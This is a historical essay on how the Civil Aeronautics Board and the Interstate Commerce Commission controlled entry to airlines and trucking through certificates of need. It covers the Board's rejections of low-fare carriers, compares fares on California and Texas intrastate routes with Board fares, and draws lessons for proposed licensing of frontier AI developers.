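# Entry Control by the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Interstate Commerce Commission, and What It Implies for Licensing Frontier AI Developers

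## How federal certificates controlled entry to airlines and trucking

From the late 1930s to the late 1970s, a company that wanted to fly passengers between two American states, or haul most kinds of freight across a state line for paying customers, needed a federal licence, the certificate of public convenience and necessity, for that particular service. The Civil Aeronautics Board issued certificates to airlines, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress had created in 1887 to regulate railroads, issued them to truckers. Either agency could refuse an applicant simply because the public already had enough carriers. Entry control means that a firm may not start or extend a business without government permission, which officials can refuse. Congress dismantled most of the system in 1978 and 1980.

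Some current proposals would introduce a licence for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, or would have a government body examine each model before release. One worry is that such a licence would protect the companies that already hold one, as the transport certificates did. Whether this worry is sound depends on which features of the transport certificates did the harm and whether a licence for frontier AI developers would have them.

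### Why Congress passed the two laws

In the early 1930s, a driver could enter trucking with one truck bought on credit, but it was hard to make money because the Depression had shrunk the volume of freight. Colorado's governor at the time owned trucks, and in a recollection later printed by the U.S. Senate, he described "sending good money after bad" until he gave up and sold them.

A carrier that has already paid for its vehicles will accept any rate that covers fuel and wages, since some income is better than none. When every carrier does this, rates drop below the full cost of the service, owners put off repairs, firms fail, and shippers cannot rely on getting a truck. Contemporaries called this destructive competition. Justice Louis Brandeis had made the general case for certificates in a 1932 Supreme Court dissent, quoted at length in *Competition Under the Civil Aeronautics Act* (Highsaw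 and Burt, 1945). Legislatures had first required certificates of railroads, then of street railways and other utilities, because they increasingly believed that sometimes "free competition might be harmful to the community".

The weak point in the argument is the comparison between trucking and utilities. Money spent on a second water main down the same street can't be recovered, but the owner of a surplus truck can sell it or drive it to another town. In *The Effects of Entry Control in Surface Transport*, Nelson (1965) accepted closed entry for utilities but thought competition in trucking was workable, with room for a great many firms on busy routes.

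Railroads had a more direct interest. The Commission had long regulated their rates, and since 1920 they had needed its certificate to build a new line. Interstate truckers were subject to neither rule and could undercut the railroads on the most valuable freight. In the *Motor Carrier Act* (1935), the U.S. Congress put trucks under the same Commission and let it set both minimum and maximum rates, which limited how far truckers could undercut competitors. Congress also restricted the railroads' ownership of trucking firms, which they might not have wanted.

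The airlines asked to be regulated. They were small, fast-growing and mostly unprofitable, and they relied on government mail payments. Time's *Airlines Associated* reported that the scheduled carriers had formed their own lobby, the Air Transport Association, led by a retired colonel, Edgar Gorrell. He testified before a House committee in 1937. *Competition Among Domestic Trunk Airlines* summarises the case Congress heard, which was that air transport was "wide open to destructive competition" and that unbridled rivalry might be more dangerous than monopoly. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, a federal commission had already recommended in 1935 that the government regulate all air transport much as it regulated railroads. When Representative Lea explained the bill to the House in May 1938, he named two essential needs, "security and stability in the route and protection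 against cutthroat competition".

In the *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938), the U.S. Congress then told the new agency to seek competition "to the extent necessary to assure the sound development" of air transport. People have read that phrase in opposite ways. Highsaw and Burt, attorneys at the Board, thought the law was meant primarily to protect the industry from excessive competition. *Antitrust Issues In The Air Transportation Industry* instead finds a moderately pro-competition policy, which the regulators then applied more zealously than Congress may have foreseen. Lea's speech supports the attorneys' reading. The law's wording does little to settle the question, because Congress did not define "public convenience and necessity" and left the agencies to decide what it meant.

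### Fitness and need

Both laws required a common carrier, meaning one that served the general public, to pass the same two tests. The applicant had to be "fit, willing, and able" to perform the service properly and obey the rules (the fitness test), and the public convenience and necessity had to require the service (the need test). Contract carriers, truckers who worked for particular customers under individual agreements, faced a softer need test, under which their service had to be "consistent with the public interest".

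Prairie Airways, an invented applicant, asks the Board in 1941 for permission to fly between two cities that two established airlines already serve. It has four airworthy aircraft, licensed pilots, enough capital to survive two bad years, and a plan to charge 25 percent less than the going fare. The Board posts notice of the application and sets a public hearing. Both established airlines file protests, the formal objections that the Act allowed any interested person to make, but nobody disputes that Prairie is fit.

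On the question of need, the two airlines testify that their own flights leave half empty. Industry figures would have supported them, since domestic airlines filled only 55 percent of their seats in November 1939, according to the Civil Aeronautics Journal's *Civil Aviation in 1939* (1940). The Board may conclude that travellers can already get a seat when they want one, that Prairie would mostly take passengers from the other two, and that the public therefore does not require a third airline. If it makes that finding, it must reject Prairie, because under the statute the application "shall be denied".

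Congress told the Board to promote economical service at reasonable charges, but the Board could regulate fares directly, so it could treat a high fare as something to correct in a rate case rather than a reason to admit a new competitor. Highsaw and Burt note that state commissions, which had been issuing certificates for years, generally thought lower rates were not enough on their own to justify one. The Interstate Commerce Commission went further. According to Nelson, it ruled early on that an offer of lower rates could not count at all in judging whether existing service was adequate. Low prices could even hurt an applicant, because the more customers it seemed likely to win, the more damage its rivals could show.

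A Board that believed in competition could have certificated Prairie under the same statute, and the Board's treatment of real applicants is documented. The example shows only that the need test let existing firms shift the focus of a hearing from the newcomer to their own welfare. The fitness test gave them much less basis for objecting. Nelson found that it seldom led to a denial in trucking.

A legislature can also require one test without the other. When Congress brought freight forwarders (companies that gather small shipments into larger loads) under the Commission in 1942, it required them to show that they were able to do the work and that their service was consistent with the public interest. But until 1957 it barred the Commission from refusing a permit solely because the newcomer would compete with existing forwarders. Nelson describes the result as close to free entry. Modern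 airline law separates the tests more completely. Under the U.S. Code (2017), every airline must still prove itself fit, willing and able, but the public-convenience test remains only for foreign routes. Even on those routes, the burden of proof has shifted to opponents, who must show that the service would be inconsistent with public convenience and necessity.

### Firms already in business

Carriers already operating before the laws passed had grandfather rights, which let them get licences without showing need. An airline that had flown continuously from May 14, 1938 until the certificate rules took effect could apply within 120 days of the law's passage and claim a certificate for its existing routes "upon proof of such fact only", unless its service had been inadequate and inefficient. For truckers the date was June 1, 1935, or July 1 for contract carriers. Both laws used dates some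 weeks before they passed, so a firm could not qualify by starting up once it was clear they would pass.

One argument for grandfathering was fairness, since without it Congress would have made thousands of existing businesses ask permission to keep operating. It also made the industry's structure on one particular day the legal starting point for what followed. Seventeen domestic airlines appear in the Civil Aeronautics Journal's traffic figures for November 1939, and four of them (American, United, Eastern and Transcontinental & Western) flew about 83 percent of the passenger-miles. The larger airlines that received their main routes by grandfather right became known as the trunk carriers.

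Existing carriers did not always get grandfather certificates. In March 1940 the Civil Aeronautics Journal (1940) reported that the airline regulators had refused Condor Air Lines one for a route between Alameda and Monterey in California. In trucking, according to Nelson, the Commission received so many grandfather applications, about 90,000, that it could not decide most of them until 1941 or later.

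### What the agencies controlled

Entry was one power among several. The table sets out the main ones as Congress first wrote them.

| | Airlines, 1938 Act | Trucking, 1935 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A certificate naming the end points and stops of each route | A certificate naming the service and the routes or territory; a permit for contract carriers |
| Exit | No airline could abandon a route without a hearing and approval | No matching clause in the sections on certificates |
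| Prices | Airlines published their fares and gave 30 days' notice of changes; the agency could prescribe fares | The Commission could suspend a new rate for up to 180 days and set maximum or minimum rates |
| Mergers | Approval required, and none allowed that would create a monopoly and restrain competition or endanger another airline | Approval required, with an exception for small deals involving 20 vehicles or fewer |
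| Agreements between firms | Airlines filed them; approval brought relief from antitrust law | Antitrust relief for approved mergers only |
| Left alone | Schedules, aircraft and seating | The number of trucks a carrier ran; private carriers and farm haulage, apart from safety rules |

The trucking law had large gaps. It required no certificate for companies carrying their own goods in their own trucks, farmers taking crops to market, or truckers carrying only livestock, fish or unprocessed farm products. The important gap in the airline law was in schedules and equipment. Airlines that could not freely cut fares could still add flights, and they did much of their competing that way. Congress also let the Board exempt an airline from the certificate requirement if its operations were so limited or unusual that the rules would be an undue burden.

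Truckers did not get the general antitrust protection that airlines received for agreements among competitors, at least at first. Two months after the trucking law passed, Freer (1935) reminded truckers in a speech, *The Relations of Federal Antitrust Laws to Interstate Motor Transportation*, that "other and older duties" under the antitrust laws remained.

### Safety had its own licences

The 1938 law dealt with safety separately from entry, so keeping unsafe aircraft out of the sky did not require these limits on entry. Its safety part had separate certificates for pilots and mechanics, for each aircraft, and for the airline as an operator. An airline could hold all of them and still have no right to sell a ticket from Chicago to New York.

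The Civil Aeronautics Authority at first handled both kinds of licence. In 1940 President Roosevelt split its work between two agencies. The Civil Aeronautics Administration certified aircraft and airmen, while the new Civil Aeronautics Board was responsible for economic regulation, accident investigation and safety rules (Library of Congress, 2022). In 1958 Congress moved the rule-writing to a new Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration.

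By the 1970s, the safety regulator inspected airlines whether or not the Board controlled their routes. GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, a 1977 report by Congress's auditors, cited studies that found that economic regulation had little effect on airline safety and that an airline's profits did not correlate with its fatality rate. The second finding counts against the most plausible argument that economic regulation improves safety, which is that protected airlines earn more and so can spend more on maintenance. Even the airlines' trade association agreed that safety was not an argument for or against economic regulation.

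Trucking law separated safety rules from entry control in a different way. The Commission handled both, but Congress applied the rules on drivers' hours, driver qualifications and equipment even to the farm trucks it exempted from needing certificates.

### Rent, capture and good faith

Economists use "rent" to mean income above what is needed to keep a firm or worker in the business. If an airline would fly a route for $20 a ticket but charges $27 because no one else may fly it, the extra $7 is rent. Employees may bargain for part of the rent. Where a firm can sell its licence, as carriers could with the agency's approval, the buyer may pay the seller for years of rent in advance.

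Regulatory capture occurs when an agency serves the firms it regulates more than the public, and it can happen without bribery. An established carrier had a strong reason to send lawyers to a hearing on a new rival. The passengers who would each have saved a few dollars had little reason to attend, and most never learned about the hearing.

Many people at the time believed that entry control honestly served the public. The Colorado governor who had lost money on trucks thought the 1935 law "brought order out of chaos". A common carrier had to serve everyone on its route, including customers who were costly to serve, and the Commission argued in 1938 that regular carriers could not do so economically if others took "the cream of the traffic". The same reasoning applied to airline service to small towns. An airline needed permission to drop an unprofitable route, and protected profits on busy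 routes could help pay for it. Congress also took some care over who regulated the airlines. It barred the five regulators from owning aviation stock and allowed no more than three of them to come from one party.

Early results also looked good. Domestic airlines carried about 1.9 million passengers in 1939, 41 percent more than the year before, and the Civil Aeronautics Journal partly credited the industry's bright prospects to the "stability made possible by the economic provisions" of the new law. But the regulators published the journal themselves, and it credited much of the extra traffic to the airlines' safety record.

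The evidence for which reading better fits the later record comes from the 1970s, when Congress finally examined it. The difference matters to anyone drafting a new licence. Better officials might have solved the problem if it arose because officials favoured the airlines out of loyalty or ambition. But if officials were sincerely applying a test of whether existing carriers could handle the traffic, other honest and capable people would have refused many of the same applicants.

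## Airlines the Civil Aeronautics Board turned away

Air travel in the United States grew more than 240-fold between 1938 and the start of 1978, but the Civil Aeronautics Board never gave a new domestic airline a trunk certificate in that period, according to *Airline Deregulation* (Ascik, 1978), a Heritage Foundation briefing written while Congress was debating how far to dismantle the system. The number of trunk carriers fell. In *Statement of Brock Adams, Secretary, United States Department of Transportation*, Adams (1977) told a Senate subcommittee that nineteen airlines had entered by grandfather right and that eleven remained, "including Pan Am". *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry* (Levine, 1976) gives a fall from sixteen to ten.

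Counts of the original airlines and of the survivors differ. Nineteen domestic passenger airlines received grandfather certificates, but three were gone by the end of World War II. Marquette sold out to Transcontinental & Western (later Trans World Airlines, or TWA) in 1940, Wilmington-Catalina stopped flying in 1942, and Mayflower merged into another airline in 1944 without ever flying under its certificate. Levine started from the remaining sixteen, which mergers later reduced to ten. Adams reached eleven by adding Pan American, an international airline that was not among the original nineteen.

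All six of the later departures were mergers. According to Levine, the Board protected investors by using fares and good routes to help ailing airlines and, when that failed, by letting stronger airlines absorb them. The routes then passed to another trunk, so the failure of an established airline made no room for a new one.

### The coach operators

For some years, some airlines could operate without a certificate. In December 1938 the regulators exempted nonscheduled carriers, airlines that did not offer regular flights between fixed points, from most of the economic rules, though not from the safety rules. They intended the exemption for small operators who flew on request. After the war, surplus transport planes came on the market and many trained pilots needed work. Time reported that officials estimated more than 2,730 nonscheduled companies had started up, most of them founded by veterans.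 Only a small minority flew airliners. The Board had registered 162 operators of large aircraft by August 1948, when it stopped accepting more.

These larger operators targeted the busiest routes. In 1948 one of them charged as little as $88 to fly between Los Angeles and New York, when the certificated airlines charged $143. Time's *Aviation Death Sentence* reported that one owner, Fred Miller of Air America, kept his costs down by putting 60 seats in planes that usually held 44, serving no meals and buying no uniforms for his staff. The nonscheduled carriers invented coach at a time when the certificated airlines sold only first class. Time also noted that some nonscheduled carriers had poor safety records.

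The Board's main complaint was that the exempt airlines had begun to fly too regularly. The D.C. Circuit's *Civil Aeronautics Bd. v. Am. Air Transp., Inc* (1952) describes how the Board narrowed the exemption in steps. In 1947 the Board said that an exempt airline's flights must be so infrequent that nobody could infer "a uniform pattern" from them. In 1949 it ended the general exemption for large aircraft and made each operator apply for its own. By May 1950 it had 96 applications, and it announced that it would deny any from an airline that had consistently flown regular routes. As evidence of abuse it cited the New York–Miami route, where 21 of these airlines had flown 1,017 one-way trips from July to December 1949, though that many flights also suggests demand for the service.

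The Board believed that Congress had made "security of route" the basis of the whole system, and these airlines were flying certificated routes without a certificate. It also said that those flying regular routes engaged in unfair practices most often. This reasoning led it to adopt a rule in March 1951 that limited how often the airlines, which it now called large irregular carriers, could fly a route. In any four weeks, a carrier could make no more than three flights in the same direction between New York and Miami or several other pairs of cities, and no more than eight between any other pair. It could not fly on the same day of successive weeks, and it had to take breaks from a route at irregular intervals.

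Two airlines that flew mainly from Miami, American Air Transport and Miami Airlines, sued to block the rule. Each had made more than 600 trips in 1950, at fares comparable to railroad coach fares. The trial judge found that they obeyed all the safety regulations and served "a useful public purpose", and that the case involved no question of public safety. He blocked the rule because the Board had not held a proper evidentiary hearing before cutting back their businesses. The three appeals judges each took a different view, but in November 1952 they agreed to send the case back for more evidence.

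North American Airlines was the most successful and most brazen of these operators. It was a group of nominally separate irregular carriers, eventually five, that shared a name, crews and aircraft and combined their irregular flights into a scheduled service. In 1953 the group took in about $10.5 million, nearly nine-tenths of it from scheduled flights. It was more a nuisance than a threat to the trunks, since the certificated airlines took in over $1 billion from scheduled flights that year.

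The group also tried to enter the market legally. On April 3, 1953, three of its carriers and their affiliates applied to fly coach service between large cities, including a route from San Francisco through Los Angeles, Denver and Chicago to New York. According to Chief Judge Edgerton (1957) in *North Am. Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd*, the applicants asked the Board to hear all or part of their proposal alongside the regional cases it was already working on. The Board split the proposal, putting the part east of Chicago into a New York–Chicago case, the part from Los Angeles to Chicago into a Denver case, and the rest elsewhere. When the applicants asked a year later to have the eastern part heard in the Denver case too, the Board refused because the request was late and would have made the case much larger.

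On the merits, North American argued that the country needed another trunk carrier and that no other airline had its record with low-fare coach service. The Board's hearing examiner answered that the Board's problem was still "to increase competition while strengthening existing carriers" so that they could support themselves. In an earlier case, the Board had accepted that coach service was good but had not concluded that it should certificate the airlines offering it. It now gave new routes to Continental and Western, largely to strengthen them, and judged that North American's service would be less effective than what other airlines could provide.

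The Board considered fitness only after that. It said it could not find North American "willing" to obey the law, given its past violations. This was reasonable, since the company had built its business on evading a rule, and a regulator with no need test might also have turned it down. But the appeals court did not rely on this finding. Edgerton upheld the refusal in January 1957 because the Board had validly found that the other airlines' proposals were in the public interest and that North American's were not, and he saw no useful purpose in reviewing the finding on willingness. On that reasoning, an applicant with a spotless record could also have lost. North American's best-known offence, flying a regular schedule without a certificate, was an offence only because of entry control. The group shut down in 1957.

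Established airlines sometimes opposed the irregulars more strongly than the Board did, and they could use the law to stop it from easing entry. The irregulars had carried troops and freight in the Berlin airlift and the Korean War, the Justice Department supported them, and senators had attacked the Board for suppressing them while it subsidised expensive service for the few. In 1955 the Board relented, renaming them supplemental carriers and letting 49 of them fly up to ten scheduled trips a month between any two cities. The certificated airlines sued and won in 1956 because the Board had used its exemption power improperly. The Board tried again with certificates, but United, Eastern, Pan American and the Santa Fe Railway challenged it in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board*, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against the Board in 1960.

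In 1962 Congress confined supplemental carriers to charters after a two-year transition. The November 1961 crash of a plane operated by Imperial Airlines, a financially shaky supplemental, had turned opinion against them. The trunk airlines kept suing over what counted as a charter after the law passed. In 1966 all but one of them, along with Pan American, were petitioners in *American Airlines, Inc., et al., Petitioners*, which Judge Tamm called part of a "protracted and absorbing battle".

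### World Airways asks twice

World Airways was the largest of the supplemental carriers and a much harder applicant to dismiss. Its president, Edward Daly, had bought it for $50,000 in 1950. *Airlines*, a profile of the charter business published in Time in the 1960s, put the value of his 81 percent share at $278 million. The company then had six Boeing 707s, with three more due that year, and had just signed a contract to fly 32,000 people on package tours. Around 1967, World asked the Board to let it fly scheduled nonstop jets from coast to coast for $75 one way, about half of what the certificated airlines had charged in 1948.

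On April 2, 1975, World, still a charter airline, applied again, this time to fly between Newark and Baltimore in the East and Oakland and Ontario, California, in the West. It planned to pack the seats closely, fill most of them, use secondary airports and charge $89. It also wanted to keep its charter business.

The Board dismissed this application in January 1976 without considering whether the public needed the service or whether World could provide it. Its reason was the 1962 law. Congress had said then that an airline with scheduled routes could not also obtain a supplemental certificate, and the Board inferred that an airline with a supplemental certificate could not obtain scheduled routes either. Otherwise, it argued, an airline's rights would depend on which certificate it got first.

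World sued. Seven of the ten trunks and Pan American joined the case, and Oakland and its port argued on World's side. In December 1976, Judge McGowan ruled in *World Airways, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board* that the Board had misread the law. Congress had written the ban in one direction only, to protect the young charter airlines from domination by the big scheduled ones, but the Board had used it to protect the scheduled airlines. McGowan accepted that Congress wanted to shield the scheduled airlines from unregulated competition, but he did not think this meant shielding them from a competitor that the Board itself, after a full hearing, might find to be in the public interest.

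He also stressed how little World had won. Twenty months after applying, it had established only that the Board could legally consider its application. The court had not awarded it a route or told the Board to grant one.

### Hearings without a deadline

Ordinary procedure, some of which courts had required in the name of fairness, was much of the reason both companies lost. The court records do not show that either lost because an official disliked it.

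In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled in a dispute between two radio stations that a regulator must hear two applications together if granting one would rule out granting the other, because otherwise the second applicant's hearing would be a formality. The courts soon extended the rule to airlines. Two airlines can fly the same route, unlike two radio stations on one frequency, but the Second Circuit explained in *E. Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd* (1959) that judges treated route applications as exclusive "as a matter of economic fact" when the traffic would support only one of them. This test assumes how much traffic there would be, which is what a newcomer with low fares most wants to dispute.

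The Board's route cases became very large. Justice Black, writing for the Supreme Court in 1950, described one that combined some 45 applications from 25 airlines. In such hearings, the Board chose among many plans for a whole region, and an established airline had advantages unrelated to its costs. It could offer connections to the cities it already served, as Ascik pointed out, and the Board could use the award to improve the airline's finances. The established airline could also apply for the route itself and oppose the other applicants, while a newcomer carried the burden of proof throughout.

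The Board also had no fixed deadline. The law required it to act "as speedily as possible", and Adams wanted Congress to replace that phrase with time limits. TWA asked in 1945 to serve Denver. The Board was still holding a preliminary conference on the request in February 1953, and the lawsuit over the outcome ended in 1957. Court challenges took more time. In *Delta Air Lines Inc v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1977), which Delta, Pan American, National and American brought against the Board, the D.C. Circuit heard oral argument in September 1976 and issued its decision nine months later.

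Delay hurt established airlines too, as TWA's long wait for Denver shows, but it hurt new companies more. Delta or TWA could wait ten years for a new route while earning money on its old ones, but a company formed to fly that route had to keep its investors, aircraft and lawyers together with no income from it. Any evidence the company gave about costs and traffic also went out of date in the meantime. The Board could therefore keep a new company out by delaying its application, without refusing it.

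### The freeze of the early 1970s

In the early 1970s the Board ran a route moratorium. Adams testified in 1977 that for several years it failed to respond to applications, even from airlines that already held certificates. He said the Board's own witnesses had been "quite open" about this. The moratorium had ended by the time he testified, though people still complained of slow decisions.

The airlines at the time had too many seats because they competed by adding flights instead of lowering fares. Levine put the trunk airlines' load factor, the share of seats filled with paying passengers, at 50 to 55 percent over most of the preceding decade. Either lower fares or fewer flights could have reduced the number of empty seats. The Board chose fewer flights, and let airlines serving the same route agree to cut them.

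The Board's approval could shield these agreements from antitrust law. They also let airlines agree to restrict their schedules, which the Board had no power to make them do. Levine listed these agreements, together with mergers, among the help that weaker airlines sought from the Board. Supporters could point out that half-empty jets waste fuel and pollute the air, and one advocate wanted to extend the practice well beyond the few agreements already approved. The Board opened a broad investigation into whether to do so. In January 1975 it also approved a deal in which TWA and Pan American temporarily rearranged some of their routes across the Atlantic and the Pacific.

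The moratorium and the capacity agreements followed from the Board's view that it should look after the health of the airlines it had already certificated. In a bad year for the airlines, that meant fewer flights and no new competitors. The Board had acted on the same view some twenty years earlier when it turned away North American, and it had given its reasons in public and persuaded a court that they were lawful. Robert Timm, the Board's chairman for part of this period, accepted a trip from the industry he regulated. His being friendlier with the airlines than with their customers can't have helped, but the Board's view of its job predated him.

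### Who did get in

The Board did let in many airlines. Ascik counted 86 that had joined the market since 1938, and Adams acknowledged "some entry, but not nearly enough".

The largest group was the local service carriers, which the Board created to bring flights to small cities. By January 1944 it had 435 applications. It certificated 23 carriers between 1943 and 1949 and one more in 1950, although several never began service. The need test therefore left the Board free to admit new companies when it wanted to. It wanted these because they would serve places the trunks did not, and it tried to confine them to those places. Their certificates were temporary at first, and the Board declined to renew three because the airlines needed too much subsidy. Congress made the certificates permanent in 1955 against the wishes of the Board, which had promised the trunks that these airlines would never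 become full competitors. The Board first let one compete directly with a trunk in 1957, when Mohawk began competing with American between Syracuse and New York.

Mergers had reduced the local service carriers to eight by 1977, and Adams put their share of domestic passenger travel at about 10 percent. In 1978 United alone offered more than twice as many seat-miles (one seat flown one mile) as all eight together.

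Commuter airlines had much more freedom. From 1952 the Board exempted anyone flying aircraft of up to 12,500 pounds from its entry controls, and in 1972 it raised the limit to planes with about 30 seats. A commuter airline needed safety approval from the aviation authorities but could otherwise fly wherever it liked. This arrangement was close to a licence with a fitness test and no need test, and the Board ran it for a quarter of a century alongside its tighter controls. However, the planes were too small for a commuter airline to undercut a trunk airline between New York and Los Angeles.

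The charter airlines had large aircraft, and in the 1970s charters carried more than 30 percent of transatlantic passengers, but they could not sell an ordinary ticket to an individual. The rules on who could join a charter were so strict that some travellers lied to qualify, and when the Board caught these travellers, it prosecuted the airlines.

The Board also added competition among the trunks. WAHS's *40 Years of Airline Deregulation*, from an airline history society, describes how the Board gave longer routes after the war to small trunks that were stuck in one region. In 1946, for example, the Board let Colonial, which flew between Washington, New York and Montreal, add Bermuda to improve its finances. Such awards gave passengers on some routes a second or third airline to choose from, but seldom more. Levine found that on all but a handful of routes, no more than two or three airlines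 had permission to compete. Some airlines did not use their permission, and according to Board statistics that Ascik cited, 124 of the 500 largest nonstop markets with certificates in 1976 had no service under them.

Defenders of the system could fairly say that no airline dominated it. United, the largest, had just under 20 percent of the market, and Ascik reported that airlines earned the lowest return on investment of the country's top thirty industries. But low profits are weak evidence that fares were low, because airlines with protected fares could spend the money on extra flights and roomier seating, as Levine argued they did. Protection also didn't reliably keep small towns connected. Adams said that certificated airlines had abandoned about 180 places in the previous fifteen years, with the Board's permission.

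The entrants' share of traffic is therefore a poorer measure of competition than it seems. The Board let new companies fly to small cities, fly small planes or carry organised groups, but not sell cheap individual tickets on a busy interstate route in a full-sized aircraft, which both North American and World had proposed to do. Airlines that stayed within California or Texas could do this without the Board's permission.

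## California and Texas airlines outside federal control, and what they showed about fares

Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA) began flying within California in 1949 and at one point carried about 70 percent of passengers flying within the state. Air California followed in 1967, and Southwest Airlines started in Texas in 1971. The Constitution limits federal power over commerce to business that crosses state lines or affects business that does, so these intrastate airlines could choose routes and set fares without the Civil Aeronautics Board's approval. The three airlines were small, with 60 aircraft between them at the end of 1978 in a national fleet of more than 2,200.

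Economists studied these airlines because they came close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than a researcher put similar firms under different rules. By the mid-1960s PSA was flying the same kinds of jets as the trunk airlines, under the same federal safety regulator and partly on the same routes, but the Board did not control PSA's routes or fares.

### State rules instead of federal ones

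The Board closely policed the boundary between intrastate and interstate service. PSA could not sell joint tickets with interstate airlines or sell its own tickets outside California. In 1967 the federal safety agency wanted PSA to fly more than three miles offshore between Los Angeles and San Francisco, and PSA needed the Board's permission because that airspace lay outside the state. Hawaii had no comparable airline because a court accepted the Board's view that flights between islands passed outside the state.

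States still regulated the intrastate airlines. California's Public Utilities Commission regulated their fares, but it could not stop a new airline from starting until 1965, when the legislature gave it power over entry as well. Jordan (1975) wrote in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* that by late 1969 the commission had effectively closed the state's main routes to newcomers. It also kept PSA and Air California on separate routes, which protected Air California, the younger airline.

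In Texas, Southwest needed a certificate from the state's Aeronautics Commission, which was legally required to encourage air service within the state. In *Competition in the Airlines*, a 1977 forum in the journal *Regulation*, Kennedy, Casey and colleagues debated how far the Texas experience applied elsewhere. Southwest's president, Lamar Muse, told the forum that the Texas commission was much like the Board, except that its members believed "we know more about running an airline than they do".

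California before 1965 is therefore the only one of these cases with open entry. The later evidence compares the Board with state regulators who also controlled entry but wanted their local airlines to grow, so it is a weaker test of open entry. It still shows what it cost to fly passengers on these routes.

Open entry in California led to the business failures that Congress had feared in 1938. Many airlines opened and closed between 1949 and 1953. California Central, the largest of them, went bankrupt after a 37-day mechanics' strike and a wage increase, which Jordan thought had weakened it against cheaper rivals such as PSA. But the rivals kept flying, and from 1955 through 1964 the California airlines together filled at least 70 percent of their seats every year.

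### Two prices for one flight

In 1965, Michael Levine published the first of the main studies, *Is Regulation Necessary?*, in the Yale Law Journal. He described airlines in California that operated with little regulation and charged about half as much as the federally certificated airlines.

The gap was about as wide a decade later. Levine's *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* gives the Los Angeles–San Francisco fare in January 1976 as $22.50. A traveller who bought a ticket for the same flight outside California paid the Board's fare of $44. The Board had let United and Western match PSA's prices on such routes, but only for tickets sold within the state.

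The table adds the fares that Senator Edward Kennedy, a sponsor of one of the reform bills, gave the Regulation forum in 1977.

| Route | Year | Intrastate fare | Board fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles–San Francisco | 1976 | $22.50 | $44 |
| Dallas–San Antonio | 1977 | $25, or $15 on nights and weekends | $41 |
| Miami–Orlando | 1977 | $18 | $36 |
| San Diego–San Francisco (456 miles) | 1977 | $32 | – |
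| Boston–Washington (399 miles) | 1977 | – | $56 |

A common objection was that California has mild weather, while snow and crowded airports make flying in the Northeast more expensive. This could explain part of the difference between the last two rows, where the fares are about 7 and 14 cents a mile. It can't explain the differences within the first three rows, because each row compares fares between the same two cities.

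### How the intrastate airlines kept costs down

In his 1970 book *Airline Regulation in America*, the economist William Jordan made a fuller comparison, using routes in California and the Northeast Corridor. According to Reason's *Trends* (1973), a news column in a libertarian magazine, he concluded that interstate fares in 1965 would have been 32 to 47 percent lower without the Board.

Jordan traced the difference to how the airlines used their planes and staff. Both groups flew their aircraft for about the same number of hours a day. But the California airlines had no first class, and they usually fitted 5 to 10 percent more seats than even all-coach versions of the same aircraft. Their load factor, the share of seats filled, averaged 71.2 percent over twelve years, compared with 59.1 percent in the trunks' coach service.

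Jordan credited the intrastate airlines' fuller planes to their managers rather than to California's unusually busy routes, as some people do. He compared how the two groups of airlines scheduled flights on the same three major city pairs and found that the intrastate airlines had matched their flights more closely to the times when people travelled.

Kennedy's figures for the Boeing 727 show how much seating and load factors affect the cost per passenger. PSA fitted 158 seats and filled 60 percent of them, so an average flight carried about 95 people. American Airlines fitted 121 seats in the same airframe and filled 55 percent, or about 67 people. Suppose, for illustration, that a flight cost either airline $2,000. PSA would need about $21 from each passenger to cover it and American about $30, so PSA's cost per passenger would be 30 percent lower. Most of the difference comes from the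 extra seats. With PSA's seating and American's load factor, the cost per passenger would still be 23 percent below American's.

The example assumes that a fuller plane costs no more to fly. This is nearly true of the cost of pilots and landing, but less true of fuel. The example also leaves out costs that rise with each passenger, such as reservations and baggage handling. Even if the 30 percent figure is accurate, it is too small to explain fares that were half the Board's.

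Much of the rest came from higher output per employee. In 1965 PSA produced 804,000 passenger-miles (one passenger carried one mile) per employee, compared with 333,000 for the trunks. These figures overstate PSA's advantage because the trunks also employed people to handle cargo. After allowing for this, Jordan judged that PSA's output per employee was about twice the trunks' average and almost 60 percent above that of Western, a trunk that did much of its flying in California. PSA also had a simpler network to run. Before 1965 it had never served more than five airports at once, while United served 89 cities in 1972 with several types of aircraft, which made the work of its pilots, mechanics and schedulers more complicated.

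It is less clear whether the intrastate airlines also paid lower wages. Edwin Colodny, president of Allegheny Airlines, a local service carrier, told the forum that "cut-rate labor" had pushed down wages in Texas. Muse replied that his new first officers earned $800 a month, $50 more than Allegheny's, and his captains $57,000 a year. Kennedy said the low-fare airlines' pilots and mechanics belonged to the same national unions as those at the trunk airlines and earned the same. However, none of PSA's staff had been unionised before 1971.

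Albert Casey, American's president, complained that critics ignored the meals his airline served on long flights, but he put their cost at about $4, or 2 percent of the ticket price. A full galley also displaces seats, but only a few. When GAO, Congress's auditors, put a full galley into a 727 laid out like PSA's, the number of seats fell from 158 to 153.

### Keeler's hypothetical fares

No intrastate airline could fly New York–Los Angeles, so a comparison of two California fares, however accurate, could not directly show what an unregulated airline would charge on that route. In 1972 Theodore Keeler, an economist at Berkeley, tried to estimate such fares by calculating what an unregulated airline would have to charge on 30 busy interstate routes. GAO later described his method in detail.

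Keeler used the trunks' costs in 1967–69 to build equations for the total cost of a flight, given its distance and duration. He then estimated what flights would cost if the airlines operated differently. Each route would use one of three efficient aircraft, chosen by distance, such as the 727 for trips of 350 to 900 miles. All seats would be coach, spaced about as closely as PSA's, and 60 percent of them would be filled. He counted a 12 percent pre-tax return on capital as a cost, because investors would not fund an airline that earned less than other companies. He divided the total cost by the number of passengers to get the fare that would just cover it.

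He compared this with the lowest daytime coach fare regularly available. The published fares were 20 to 95 percent higher. With 1972 data, the range was 48 to 84 percent, according to Reason.

These percentages look larger than Jordan's because Keeler expressed the gap as a percentage of the lower fare, while Jordan used the higher fare. A fare of $150 is 50 percent above a fare of $100, but $100 is 33 percent below $150. Jordan's 32 to 47 percent is equivalent to a markup of roughly 47 to 89 percent by Keeler's measure.

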